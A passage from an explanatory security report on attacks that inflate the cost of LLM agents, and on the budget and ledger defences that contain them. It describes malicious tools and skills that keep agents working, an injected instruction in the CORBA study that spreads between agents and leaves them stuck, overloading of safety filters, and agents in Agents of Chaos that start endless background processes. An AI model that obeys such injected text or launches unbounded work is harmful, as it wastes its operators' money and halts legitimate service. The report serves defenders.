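The outcome varied widely between models. On Mistral-Large, the median ratio was 4,337 under the simplest attack and 24 in ordinary sessions. On Llama 3.3 70B, the simplest attack did not raise the median ratio, which was 40 compared with 42 in ordinary sessions, because all nine attacked sessions ended within two turns. Results that started small reached a median of 113 on that model. An attack that looks less suspicious at first may therefore cost the victim more, because the agent keeps working.

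The number of turns explains much of the difference between models. Across 24 combinations of model and attack, the ratio rose with the average number of turns (rank correlation 0.79). When Zhang and colleagues cut off recorded attacks after two to four turns, the gap between the more and less affected models fell from a factor of 4 to about 1.5.

An attack can add little to the cost of a short run, before the history builds up. In a separate test, ordinary and attacked sessions both made exactly four tool calls, and costs were calculated with cache discounts. The simplest attack raised the cost by 25% on one provider and 31% on another. Results that started small had almost no effect on cost on one provider and cost 12% less than ordinary results on the other. Another comparison, on tasks with three tool steps, isolated the effect of keeping the full history, which cost 21% to 36% more than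 shortening or deleting it.

These matched tests are a better guide to what the attacker adds per call than the gap between $3.40 and $0.025, part of which arose because the ordinary sessions had a different task. On one model, Qwen-3-235B, every ordinary session ended after a single model call.

The models' age is another reason for caution. The six families include GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, which companies have largely been able to replace with much stronger models. A newer model might detect useless pages and stop, or it might continue for longer because it is better at long tasks. The 243 sessions cannot show which. Their records also omit the maximum number of turns, so it is unclear how many of the long sessions would have continued without that limit.

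### A ratio of 14,293 and a bill of $3.40

The two figures are compatible because the ratio depends heavily on the length of the starting input. In the 20-call example, a starting input of 2,000 text tokens gives a ratio of 115. With a starting input of only 100, the same tool results would give a ratio of 1,920, about 17 times as high, even though the total would fall from 230,000 to 192,000 text tokens and the bill would be slightly lower.

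The first inputs in the experiment were evidently short. A ratio of 40 after two turns, as on Llama 3.3 70B, means that the second input was almost 39 times as long as the first. Company agents usually start with much longer inputs. Anthropic's standard set of browser tools alone adds about 6,600 text tokens to a request. An attack on such an agent would produce a far lower ratio for the same amount of wasted work.

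Text tokens are also cheap. If the first input had 100 text tokens, a ratio of 14,293 would mean a total of 1.43 million, which would cost $2.86 at Claude Sonnet 5.5's input price of $2 per million. A defender should therefore look at the total and its price, and use the ratio only to compare runs that start from similar inputs.

A charge of a few dollars matters only if it recurs. If the compromised service is the shop's parcel tracker, every genuine question about a parcel can start another expensive run, so the attacker does not have to generate the traffic. In the experiment, the average attack cost $0.82 and the average ordinary session $0.014. With 1,000 questions a day, the shop would pay $24,600 over 30 days instead of $420. Zhang and colleagues priced all input at the full rate, so caching would lower the sum. A reduction of 80%, near the top of the range Lumer and colleagues measured,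 would still leave about $4,900.

This attack takes far less traffic than the older attack on cloud functions. The $40,000 cost in the simulation by Kelly and colleagues required about 1.4 billion requests. At $0.82 each, about 49,000 agent runs would cost as much.

The likelihood of such a loss is still unknown. Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker already controls an approved tool, and they do not estimate how often attackers gain that control or whether they would have a reason to use it this way, when the same access might let them steal data or redirect a payment.

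A spending cap limits the loss but can cause an outage, a trade-off Kelly and colleagues had already noted for cloud functions. At $0.82 each, about 610 runs would use up the $500 monthly cap on Anthropic's lowest standard tier. At 1,000 runs a day, that would take less than 15 hours. The provider would then refuse further calls, including the finance agent's.

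## How do loops and delegation multiply the work?

A host that keeps the full history resends it with every call, so doubling the number of steps in a run raises its cost more than doubling the length of every tool result. Steps can multiply when a tool's results keep prompting another call, when two agents hand the same work back and forth, or when each agent delegates to several others. Agent systems need all three patterns for legitimate work, and a programming mistake can make any of them keep going even without an attacker.

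### Tools that prompt another call

Many legitimate tools need more than one call. A search tool may return one page of results with a link to the next, or a payment service may report that it is still processing. In *OverServe* (2026), a study of resource attacks on agents in business software, the instructions for an automated code reviewer describe it as normal for a tool to suggest fixing a problem with other tools and then checking again. A malicious tool can follow the same pattern and return its result only after many unnecessary calls, or never.

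Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, tested a tool that withholds the correct answer until the agent has made several calls and written a long text in each. They ran 464 queries on six models in a simulator, with one agent and one tool per query. On average, the models wrote 65.51 to 658.10 times as many text tokens as they did on the same queries with a harmless version of the tool, depending on the model and the set of queries. In the most extreme case, Mistral Large wrote 57,255 text tokens per query instead of 87.

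In 76% to 96% of queries, the attack worked and the agent also completed the task, so the user would still have received an answer. Without the attack, the agent completed the task in 84% to 100% of queries.

Long calls probably account for more of this increase than the number of calls. For comparison, the researchers adapted an older attack to use six tool calls, to match their own attack's budget. Six calls would mean roughly 10,000 to 15,000 text tokens in each.

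The attack also slowed other work on the same servers. When Zhou, Zheng and colleagues ran an ordinary workload alongside the attacked queries, its speed fell by about half on average and, in the worst case, from 5,093 to 1,738 tokens a second. The attack filled 35% to 74% of the memory that the servers reserve for conversations in progress, compared with less than 1% in most ordinary runs. It also increased energy use by a factor of 100 to 560. A company that runs its own models would bear these effects directly, and a single hostile tool could delay its finance agent even without a rate limit.

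In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) studied loops that run through several tools by adding 14 hostile tools to an agent's ordinary ones. Each hostile tool made a plausible demand, such as a further check or a revision, and its result directed the agent to another call, until the agent was back where it had started. One test ran Qwen-Code, a coding agent with 44 ordinary tools, on seven programming problems with and without the hostile tools, and counted both input and output tokens.

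The attack raised average token use by a factor of 5.5 on DeepSeek-V3.2 and 142.4 on MiniMax-M2. On one problem, GLM-4.6 used 123 million text tokens, 971 times as many as normal. The test system stopped some runs when they exhausted their budgets. Sessions could last up to 1,000 turns, and a stricter limit would have lowered the highest ratios.

Lee, Jang and colleagues also tested a simpler general-purpose agent with 100 ordinary tools, where usage reached at most 14.59 times the normal amount. On a set of programming tasks, adding the ordinary tools made the attack stronger. GLM-4.7 used 7.6 times the normal amount with only the hostile tools and 14.6 times with both kinds. The researchers suggest that ordinary calls between the hostile ones make the repetition harder to recognise.

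The effect on accuracy depended on the task. On science questions, most models stayed about as accurate as before while using 2.5 to 10.8 times as many text tokens. On the programming tasks, three models fell below 10% accuracy. A company that checked only the answers would notice the broken code but miss the extra token use on science questions.

In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a complete installation of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, rather than a simulator. They ran it with three commercial models through their normal production services and installed a hostile skill, a package of instructions and code that gives the agent a new ability. Like the tool in *Beyond Max Tokens*, the skill required several rounds of long text before it returned the result. Total input was 2.74 to 16.40 times that of a normal request.

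At list prices, the most aggressive version raised the cost of a request from $0.02 to $0.29 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and from $0.19 to $1.01 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures ignore cache discounts, so the real bills would be lower. In the Claude request, the most expensive in the experiment, the conversation outgrew the context window and the agent did not return the expected result.

The increase was much smaller than in the simulator partly because these agents could run code. They wrote short scripts to produce the long texts, and Gemini's median output stayed below 1,300 text tokens. Most of the cost came from sending the growing history back to the model in each round. A normal request was also large to begin with, at 13,000 to 61,000 input text tokens, because OpenClaw includes its instructions and the descriptions of all enabled skills in every call.

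### Comparing 658, 142 and 16

The three studies divide different quantities by different baselines.

| Study | System under attack | Baseline | What the ratio counts | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Zheng and colleagues | One agent and one tool, in a simulator | Same query, harmless tool | Output | 65.5 to 658 |
| Lee, Jang and colleagues | One coding agent with 44 ordinary and 14 hostile tools | Same problem, ordinary tools only | Input and output | 5.5 to 142 |
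| Dong, Lu and colleagues | One agent in a full installation | Comparable normal request | Input | 2.7 to 16.4 |

A high ratio may mean only that the normal answer was short. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, the ratio of 658 comes from the test in which the model wrote the least under attack, 57,255 text tokens. In the test with the lowest ratio, the model Seed-32B wrote 85,037 tokens under attack and 1,298 without it.

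Even a single set of runs can give very different ratios. Under the most aggressive version of *Clawdrain*, input rose 16-fold and output 5-fold on Gemini, while input rose 5-fold and output 16-fold on Claude. Cost rose 15-fold on Gemini and 5-fold on Claude, close to the input ratios. Zhang and colleagues reported a ratio of 14,293, but they used another baseline, the input of a run's first call.

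*Clawdrain* is probably the best guide for a company estimating its bill, since it includes the instructions, tools and stored history of a working installation, but it covers only one agent program and three models. The attacks in all three studies also targeted a single agent, so none of the ratios includes the cost of agents passing work to each other.

### Agents that hand work back and forth

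In the online shop, the records agent might fail to find an order and ask the finance agent for the payment reference. The finance agent cannot find the payment without an order number, so it passes the ticket back. Each reply makes sense on its own, but the exchange can go on indefinitely.

Suppose both agents read the same conversation, which starts at 2,000 tokens, and every ten seconds one of them adds a 200-token message. Each message makes all later calls longer, so at Claude Opus 5.5 prices with caching, the input would cost about $3 in the first hour but about $170 over eight hours. Without caching, the eight hours would cost over $3,300.

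Loops like this occur without any attacker. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents with access to email, chat and files fell into conversations that wasted resources. After harmless requests, they also started background processes with no stopping condition. The paper cites earlier research that found circular exchanges in seven multi-agent frameworks.

In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) used software to scan the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that can repeat expensive steps without an effective limit. The software reported 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them by hand, in 47 projects. Of the confirmed cases, 14 were conversations between several agents with no limit on turns, and another 17 were loops that retried a failed step with no limit. In one example, from a sample assistant published by NVIDIA, whenever the model returned an empty answer, the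 program added a request for a real one to the conversation and called the model again.

The affected projects make up only 0.7% of the total, but this is probably an underestimate. Two other methods found seven loops that the scan missed, and the scan counted a framework's default limit as sufficient protection. However, the findings show only that a loop could continue without limit, not that one ever did. The study gives no figure for the extra cost.

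An outsider can exploit the same mistakes. Hou and colleagues assume an attacker who can only submit ordinary input, such as a ticket or a document, and uses it to make a step fail repeatedly. The attacks in *Beyond Max Tokens*, *Overthinking Loops* and *Clawdrain* all require control of a tool or skill. Exploiting a loop in the company's own code takes only a ticket that triggers it, so even the least privileged attacker can do it.

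In *CORBA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately caused loops in multi-agent systems built with two open-source frameworks, AutoGen and Camel. They gave one randomly chosen agent a harmless-looking instruction that kept it busy and made it pass the instruction on to every agent it could reach. They then counted how many agents became stuck.

With ten agents, 54% to 92% became stuck, depending on the model and framework. A simpler injected instruction, which told agents to repeat their last action and ask others to do the same, affected 29% to 64%. When all agents could read a shared chat, the attack peaked within two turns on average. When each agent could contact only some of the others, the attack took about four to eight turns to peak and affected 57% to 98% of them.

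These results show that an instruction can spread well beyond the agent that first reads it. The study measured stuck agents and the speed of the spread, but not tokens or money, so the cost can't be estimated from it. Its agents could also talk freely, while a company's agents often pass on only specific tasks in a fixed format. Newer models may react differently, because the study used models including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and many of its results appeared in the first version of the paper (2025).

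### Four sub-agents, three levels deep

Delegation can multiply work even if every agent finishes its part and stops. Suppose an agent splits a task among four sub-agents, each of them splits its part among four more, and each of those does the same. The first level has 4 subtasks, the second 16 and the third 64, for a total of 84. A depth limit of two levels would reduce the total to 20.

In general, if each agent delegates to *b* others and the work goes *d* levels deep, the number of subtasks is:

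*b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d* = *b*(*b*^*d* − 1)/(*b* − 1)

| Sub-agents per agent | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| 4 | 4 | 20 | 84 |
| 10 | 10 | 110 | 1,110 |

A depth limit alone does not keep the total number of subtasks small. If each agent can start ten sub-agents, two levels of delegation produce more subtasks than three levels with four sub-agents per agent.

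The cost depends on how much each agent does. Suppose each of the 85 agents, including the first, starts with 2,000 tokens, makes 20 model calls and receives a 1,000-token result after each call. The run would then make 1,700 calls and process almost 20 million input tokens. On Claude Opus 5.5, that input would cost about $12 with caching and $78 without, compared with $0.15 and $0.92 for a single agent. The calls would also use up the shop's limit of 600 calls a minute for almost three minutes. With only two levels of delegation, the run would make 420 calls and cost about $3 with caching. Retries at several layers would multiply these numbers further.

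Few companies would design a support system that needs 84 subtasks for one ticket, but when a model decides how to divide the work, the ticket's contents can influence the number of subtasks. A ticket that lists 40 complaints might cause far more delegation than one that asks about a parcel, and an attacker can write such a list as easily as a customer.

No single agent would have a record of the total number of calls, because each sub-agent typically starts a new conversation with only its part of the work and returns only its result. The first agent and each agent in the middle have only four requests and four answers in their conversations, and the agents at the bottom have no delegation in theirs. The run would make 1,700 calls even if every agent stayed within a limit of 20.

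Hou and colleagues describe the same gap in loops. A limit on turns inside one agent does not cover an outer loop that keeps restarting it, so an agent limited to 20 turns can use 1,000 if another component starts it 50 times. The host can calculate the total only if it records which run each call belongs to. Otherwise, the total may first appear on the provider's bill, mixed with the cost of other work.

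### Memory, disk space and safety filters

Repeated work can also exhaust the machine an agent runs on. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, tested 20 open-source agents that users can reach through a web service. Their testing tool, AgentDoS, found 36 vulnerabilities in 16 of the agents, and 15 of these vulnerabilities are listed in CVE, the public register of security flaws. In each case, someone who could only send messages to the agent could make it run out of memory or disk space.

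The number of messages the attacker needs depends on when the agent deletes its data. If it deletes the data after every reply, a single message has to exhaust the machine. If it keeps the data until the chat session ends, the attacker can send many messages in one session. If it never deletes the data, the attacker can spread the messages over many sessions.

One agent stopped each download after 30 seconds, which limited a file to about 300 megabytes. But it never deleted the files, so about 34 downloads would fill a 10-gigabyte disk. The researchers gave each agent the minimum hardware listed in its documentation, or 4 gigabytes of memory and 10 gigabytes of disk space if none was listed. A larger server would take longer to exhaust, but if several agents shared it, they could all fail at once.

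Some companies have a second model check an agent's input or planned actions for signs of an attack. If this safety filter checks every step, a loop of 40 steps causes 40 filter calls. *From Shield to Target* (2026) shows that an attacker can also overload the filter with text that triggers very long reasoning. Six older methods for overloading language models increased the filters' work by at most 20%, because a filter usually inspects a distracting task rather than trying to solve it. The newer attack instead exploits the inspection itself. If the host waits for the filter's decision before each step, an overloaded filter can delay every agent that depends on it.

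## Which limits contain the cost, and how many legitimate tasks do they stop?

A spending cap limits the bill, but an attacker can then use up the allowance and stop legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues treat the runaway bill and the halted work as two outcomes of the same attack. No setting prevents both, but a company can choose how much work stops when spending reaches a cap. If the online shop has only a monthly cap for the whole account, a compromised parcel tracker can halt all three agents, whereas a cap on each run limits the damage to the runs that use the tracker.

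### Monthly caps and late alerts

Providers offer both alerts and hard limits on monthly spending. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, an alert sends a notification but does not stop calls. A hard limit makes further calls fail until the next month or until someone raises the limit, which can interrupt production systems. It can cover one project or the whole organisation, and reaching the organisation's limit stops calls from every project.

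Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a cap on one service in one project. Once estimated spending passes the cap, the service pauses for the rest of the month unless someone lifts the cap. If an administrator lifts it during an attack, it will not trigger again that month unless they also raise the amount. The company still pays for calls in progress and for anything it spent before the cap took effect.

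Billing alerts can arrive hours late. AWS usually updates its budget information every 8 to 12 hours and warns that costs can pass a threshold before it sends the alert. In the earlier example, a compromised parcel tracker raised the cost of a run to $0.82. At 1,000 runs a day, the shop would spend about $270 to $410 between two updates.

With a monthly cap of $500, a $300 limit on the triage agent's Anthropic workspace would leave at least $200 for the other agents. But an attack could still stop ticket sorting for weeks, and the monthly total would not show which runs caused it.

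### One budget for the whole run

A limit on each call is too narrow. In the earlier delegation example, 85 agents made 1,700 calls for a total of about $12. The average call cost less than a cent, so no reasonable per-call limit would have stopped the run.

In an article about TokenOps, its open-source system for controlling agents' costs, Microsoft writes that most gateways count spending by API key, but a single run can use several keys, providers and machines. TokenOps instead attaches a run identifier to every call, including calls by agents that take over part of the work. It records each call's agent, step and cost in a ledger, so an administrator can see what a run has spent while it is still going.

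In an early version, two agents shared a $2 budget for one run, but each agent's process kept its own count, starting from zero. Together they could have spent $4 while passing every check. Microsoft fixed this by moving the count into one ledger that both agents share.

Agents that share a ledger can still overspend if two of them read it at the same moment. Suppose a run has $0.30 left and two agents each want to make a call that costs $0.20. Both see enough money and make their calls, so the run ends $0.10 over budget. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tested this problem with agents that delegated work in parallel. With an unprotected counter, the agents exceeded the budget in all 30 trials. They never exceeded it with any of the three protected versions, including a counter that only one agent could change at a time.

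In TokenOps, a strict check reads the shared ledger before every call, which delays each call by a network round trip. The default is faster because it reads a local copy and updates the shared ledger after the call, but the copy may not include what another agent has just spent.

TokenOps tries to redirect a run before halting it. At about 80% of the budget, it switches to a cheaper model and tells the agent to answer with what it has. If the next call might exceed the remaining budget, it reduces the maximum answer length or halts the run. Other rules cover repeated actions, oversized tool results and too many simultaneous calls. Ordinary code enforces all of these rules, so text in a ticket can't persuade a model to raise the limit.

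In 27 trials with two agent programs, Microsoft's rules cut the average cost of a run from $0.068 to $0.014. The share of runs that finished within the cap rose from 67% to 96%. These figures do not measure how many answers were correct, and a run that ended early with an answer based on incomplete results would still count as finished.

### Four limits in the host

Zhang and colleagues propose four limits that the host checks before it sends a tool result back to the model. The limits restrict the size of the input, its growth from one call to the next, the number of tool steps, and the run's total spending. The researchers tested three sets of values for these limits.

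| Limit | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input text tokens per session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Input text tokens per turn | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Growth between calls, in text tokens | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Growth between calls, as a multiple of the first input | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Consecutive turns with tool calls | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Tool calls in total | 10 | 15 | 30 |
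| Spending | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The growth rule compares the length of the current input, *p*(*t*), with the length of the previous one, *p*(*t* − 1). With the moderate values, the host stops the run if either condition holds:

*p*(*t*) − *p*(*t* − 1) > 10,000

*p*(*t*) − *p*(*t* − 1) > 2,000 and *p*(*t*) − *p*(*t* − 1) > 3 · *p*(1)

If a run starts with 2,000 text tokens, the rule allows results of 1,000 each but stops the run at a result of 7,000, which is more than three times the first input. A legitimate document can also break the rule. The 125,000-token research paper in the earlier example would exceed even the relaxed limit.

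The four limits together stopped all 41 recorded attacks under each set of values. The growth rule contributed the most. Without it, the simplest attack ran until between the fourth and sixth turn instead of stopping at the second, and the remaining limits let through 4.2 to 14.7 times as much usage across five of the six kinds of attack.

A recorded attack cannot adapt to a defence, so Zhang and colleagues also constructed sequences that stayed below the growth limit. The other three limits caught these sequences, and with the moderate values no run cost more than $0.105. Of 25 live attacks, the host stopped 23 before the next model call, and a message-size limit elsewhere in the system stopped the other two.

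With the moderate values, the growth rule flagged only 2 of 1,050 ordinary runs, which covered 210 tasks on five models. Both flagged runs had unusually short starting inputs, so a modest result looked like enormous growth. But the ordinary runs lasted no more than eight turns and used simulated tool results. The false alarm rate could be much higher for agents that read long documents.

The input limits also need adjusting for company agents. The agents that Lumer and colleagues used to test caching had 10,000 text tokens of instructions, so the strict limit of 8,000 per turn would block their first call.

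A simpler rule, a fixed ceiling of 20,000 input text tokens, also stopped all six kinds of attack and flagged none of the 1,050 ordinary runs. It acted later, after 4.67 turns on average rather than 2.33, and let through 26.1% of the attack's usage rather than 5.1%. A company whose inputs normally stay well below such a ceiling could start with one and add a growth rule later.

### Long tasks and tight budgets

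Fixed step limits stop long tasks even when nothing is wrong. Zhang and colleagues ran 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps, and the moderate limit of five consecutive tool turns interrupted every one at the sixth turn. When they made the step limit depend on how much the stored history was growing, it interrupted none of the 60 workflows, and the four limits still stopped all 41 recorded attacks.

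The researchers had used these workflows to design the new rule, so the result is weak evidence of how the rule would handle other tasks. The $0.10 spending limit still stopped 7 of the 60 workflows.

A separate experiment tested the spending limit on its own, using 24 tasks that each had ten checkpoints the host could verify. Agents completed 13 tasks with a fixed budget of $0.10. They completed 22 when the budget started at $0.10 and the host raised it to $0.13 after seven checkpoints and to $0.16 after ten.

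The gain cannot be credited to staging, because the staged budget was also larger. A flat budget of $0.16 might have done just as well. Caching also affected the comparison. Eight of the nine tasks that the fixed budget interrupted were in pairs where the fixed budget ran first. When it ran second, 42.7% of the input came from the cache, compared with 14.7% when it ran first, so the same $0.10 paid for more work.

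The fixed budget lowered the average cost of a session but made each completed task about 50% more expensive. It interrupted nine tasks, all after the ninth of ten checkpoints, when the company would already have paid for most of the work. The average session cost $0.099 with the fixed budget and $0.113 with the staged one, but the total cost per completed task was $0.18 with the fixed budget and $0.12 with the staged one.

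### Keeping, deleting or summarising old results

Zhang and colleagues measured an extra 21% to 36% for keeping the full history. The host can avoid this by deleting all but the latest result or by replacing older results with short summaries. The same experiment tested whether agents could still finish their tasks.

With deletion, agents on each of the two providers completed only 2 of 12 tasks that depended on earlier results. With summaries, they completed 10 on one provider and 11 on the other, about as many as with the full history.

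Ordinary code wrote these summaries without another model call. It could extract the facts that mattered because the tasks involved operations such as adding values or sorting records. The shop could summarise an order look-up the same way, keeping only the order number, price and delivery status. A customer's complaint is harder to summarise because code cannot easily identify which sentence will matter later. A model could do it, but the shop would pay for another call, and an injected instruction might survive in the summary.

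TokenOps can also store the full text of an oversized result outside the conversation and give the agent a reference to it. Nothing is lost, but the agent may have to make another call to read the part it needs.

### One budget for each subtask

In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen and colleagues combine budgets, summaries and progress checks. Before a run begins, the host loads a fixed plan of subtasks, such as finding an order, checking whether a refund is due, and paying it. The plan specifies which tools each subtask may use and how the host can verify from the company's records that the subtask is complete. The agent decides how to carry out each subtask but cannot add new ones, so it cannot increase its budget by dividing the work further.

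The host gives each subtask a budget only once. If the agent retries, restarts or changes its plan, it must use what is left. After the host verifies the subtask, any unspent budget returns to a common pool, and the next subtask receives a short structured summary instead of the whole conversation.

Before sending each model call, the host reserves enough budget for the complete input and the longest permitted answer. When the provider reports the actual usage, the host charges that amount and releases the rest of the reservation. It then checks the result before passing it to the agent.

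Subtasks that run out of budget or stop making progress can draw on a recovery pool shared by all subtasks. In the experiments, the pool held 10% of the run's total budget and allowed three attempts per run. The host never refills it, because an attacker could then cause failures on purpose to get more budget.

At every moment, the following sum must hold:

Total cap = spent + reserved + subtask budget + unallocated + recovery pool

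Suppose the shop allows 100,000 text tokens for a refund and grants 20,000 of them to the order look-up. The agent's first call takes 2,000 tokens of input and may produce up to 4,000. The agent then requests the delivery status from the compromised parcel tracker, which returns 12,000 tokens.

| Event | Spent | Reserved | Look-up budget | Unallocated | Recovery pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The run starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90,000 | 10,000 |
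| The host grants the look-up its budget | 0 | 0 | 20,000 | 70,000 | 10,000 |
| The host reserves 6,000 for the first call | 0 | 6,000 | 14,000 | 70,000 | 10,000 |
| The first call uses 2,500 | 2,500 | 0 | 17,500 | 70,000 | 10,000 |
| The next call would need 18,500, so the host refuses it | 2,500 | 0 | 17,500 | 70,000 | 10,000 |
| The host reserves 6,600 for a recovery call without the tracker's text | 2,500 | 6,600 | 17,500 | 70,000 | 3,400 |
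| The recovery call uses 3,000 and finds the order | 5,500 | 0 | 17,500 | 70,000 | 7,000 |
| The host verifies the order and closes the look-up | 5,500 | 0 | 0 | 87,500 | 7,000 |

The refused call shows the main drawback of reserving. Its input would have been 14,500 text tokens, so with a 500-token answer like the first, the call would have fitted within the remaining 17,500. The host refused it because a longer answer might not have fitted. Lowering the maximum answer length would reduce such refusals but could cut off a legitimate answer.

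Khan found that his system's default budget reservation was about four to six times the actual cost of a call. Counting the text tokens exactly beforehand brought the reservation close to the actual cost but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call. Reserved money is not lost, but other agents on the same run cannot use it in the meantime.

Reservations can also be too small. Khan points out that providers bill for some models' hidden reasoning, which the limit on the answer's length may not cover. Chen and colleagues assume that a call never uses more than its reservation. If a call does, their host ends the run, but the run is no longer guaranteed to stay within its cap.

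### Calls that finish after a timeout

A call that times out may still finish and incur a charge, so the host cannot safely return the call's budget. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example with two agents that may each make one paid call. The first agent makes its call. The second sends a call but never receives the reply, so the system assumes the call failed and returns its budget. The first agent uses that budget for another call, and then the second agent's call completes. The agents have made three calls on a budget for two, although each decision looked reasonable.

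Zhu and Wang keep the uncertain call charged until reliable evidence shows that it had no effect. In Chen and colleagues' ledger, the call would also remain under "reserved". *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system for running agents that charges the full reservation if the call's outcome cannot be established. All three protect the cap but stop some legitimate work, because a call that actually failed can leave part of the budget unusable.

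Spending limits also need to cover delegated work. In Zhu and Wang's design, a sub-agent's budget comes out of its parent's, so creating more agents does not increase the total budget. Each sub-agent can spend its share without checking a central ledger, but one may run out while others have money left. *Agent libOS* counts each charge against the agent that incurred it and every agent above it, so the first agent's limit covers everything it has delegated.

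### What the budgets saved

Chen and colleagues tested their design on 127 simulated customer service tasks, most of them from airlines, shops, telecoms and banking. They compared it with an agent that had the same plan of subtasks but no budgets, checks or recovery. Without an attack, the limits did little harm. With the model Qwen3.8-Flash, both versions completed 76% of tasks and used about 180,000 text tokens per task. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, their design completed 86% of tasks and the comparison agent 83%.

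Some results differed from the averages. With Qwen, success fell by five percentage points on the retail tasks, and the telecoms tasks used 9.1% more text tokens. A company should therefore test the limits on each kind of task it handles.

Under attack, the savings varied widely. The table shows the results for Qwen at the highest intensity of each attack.

| Attack | Text tokens per task without budgets | With budgets | Saving | Effect on completed tasks |
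|---|---|---|---|---|
| One oversized tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 76.9% | Down 3 percentage points |
| Useless text that stays in the conversation | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | Down from 57% to 43% |
| Repeated false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | Up from 43% to 48% |

The budgets saved little against repeated errors, partly because the attack was weak. It caused at most four errors per task and added only about 39,000 text tokens to normal usage. The budgets removed about 30% of that excess, compared with about 65% for persistent text and 96% for the oversized result. Because the errors stopped after four, the experiment does not show what would happen in a loop that never ends by itself.

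Persistent text produced the worst trade-off. Dividing usage by the completion rate gives about 482,000 text tokens per completed task without budgets and 495,000 with them. With budgets, the company would pay less in total, but it would complete so many fewer tasks that each would cost slightly more. The budgets would still protect the company from an attacker who added text more than the four times tested.

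Across all intensities of the three attacks, agents completed 55% to 64% of tasks with the recovery pool, compared with 21% to 31% without it. On average, they used less than 40% of the pool in each kind of attack.

The design suits routine work better than open-ended research, because the company has to write the plans in advance and its business software must let the host check whether each subtask succeeded. The host can confirm a refund by looking at the order record, but it has no database to check whether an agent has read enough about a new market.

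### Settings in order

A company can introduce the limits in roughly the order of how many legitimate tasks they are likely to stop:

1. Attach a run identifier to every call and record the agent, tools and cost. This stops nothing and supplies the data for the other settings.
2. Limit the size of tool results before they enter the conversation, and store longer ones elsewhere. Tasks with long documents will need extra calls.
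3. Replace old results with structured summaries at the end of each subtask. Test this on tasks that need details from earlier steps, since a missing fact can make them fail.
4. Give each run one budget that covers delegated work and retries, and reserve money from it before every call.
5. At about 80% of the budget, switch to a cheaper model or ask the agent to finish. Keep a small recovery pool that the agents cannot refill.
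6. Stop runs that repeat the same call without progress. Set any fixed step limit well above the longest normal task.
7. Set monthly hard limits for each agent and then for the whole organisation, with alerts well below them. These should rarely take effect, because they stop good and bad runs alike.

The run budget does not limit the number of runs. With a budget of $0.10 per run and 1,000 parcel questions a day, the compromised tracker could still cost the shop $3,000 over 30 days. That is far less than the $24,600 in the earlier example, but at that rate a monthly cap of $500 would run out in five days.

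An hourly alert on each tool's runs would help more than a lower budget per run. At 1,000 runs a day, ordinary parcel questions would cost about $0.60 an hour, and the cost would rise to more than $4 an hour if every run reached its $0.10 budget. After an alert, an administrator could disconnect the tracker on the first day while the other tools kept working.

### Choosing thresholds from normal use

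A budget should be based on the cost of completed normal runs, measured separately for each kind of task. Suppose the shop records 1,000 parcel questions. Half cost less than $0.02, 99% cost less than $0.06, and the most expensive costs $0.09. A budget of $0.06 would stop about ten legitimate runs a day, while one of $0.10 would probably stop almost none. The higher budget would also raise the shop's maximum loss from an attack through these runs from $1,800 to $3,000 a month. The shop can weigh that difference against the cost of having staff answer ten more customers a day.

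The budget must also cover the full amount reserved for the final call. A run that spends 9,000 text tokens and then reserves 6,000 for its final call needs a budget of 15,000, even if that call uses only 3,000. Chen and colleagues include the reservation in their calculation. They take the 95th percentile of what normal tasks need, add a correction based on how far other normal tasks exceeded such an estimate, and add another 2%.

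With their settings, the method needs at least 19 normal tasks. With fewer than 39, the correction equals the largest excess in the sample, so one unusual task can determine the budget. They also fit the estimate separately for each model and kind of task. The shop would need to repeat the measurement after changing an agent's model, instructions or tools.

Later measurements need to account for the unknown full cost of runs that the host stopped. A run halted at $0.10 might have needed $0.11 or $2. If the shop counted it as a normal run that cost $0.10, or left it out, its estimate of normal costs would be too low, and each new budget could stop more legitimate work than the one before.

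## How do over-broad credentials lead from an agent into other systems?

A spending limit does not restrict what an agent can reach. A tool call that copies a customer list might cost less than a cent, so even a strict budget would not prevent it. Whether the call succeeds depends on the credentials the agent can use.

In an ordinary office network, an attacker might first take over one employee's laptop through a malicious attachment. The laptop may hold little of value, so the attacker searches it for saved passwords and uses one to log in to a file server. The file server may contain the password for a backup system, and the backups may contain the payroll. Lateral movement of this kind takes time, and defenders often notice the attacker from the traces it leaves, such as a login from a machine that has never used the server before.

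An attacker who can influence an agent does not have to find credentials, because the company has already given the agent valid ones for several systems. The calls the attacker triggers also look like the agent's normal work.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a form of this called semantic privilege escalation, in which an agent has permission for each tool call it makes, but the calls' combined effect exceeds what the company meant to allow. In the online shop, the triage agent might have permission to look up customers and to answer tickets. If it looked up one customer's address and included it in an answer to another customer, an access check that considers one call at a time would approve both calls, because the agent has permission for each.

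### Drawing the routes as a graph

A defender can look for routes between systems by drawing a graph of identities (people, agents and service accounts), credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) and resources (databases, file storage and business software). An arrow from one item to another means that whoever controls the first can use the second. For example, an access token has an arrow to each service that accepts it, and a storage folder has an arrow to any password saved in it.

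To calculate an attacker's reach, the defender starts with a set *R*(0) that contains only the point the attacker controls. The defender then repeats one step until it adds nothing new:

*R*(*k* + 1) = *R*(*k*) ∪ {every point that an arrow from *R*(*k*) leads to}

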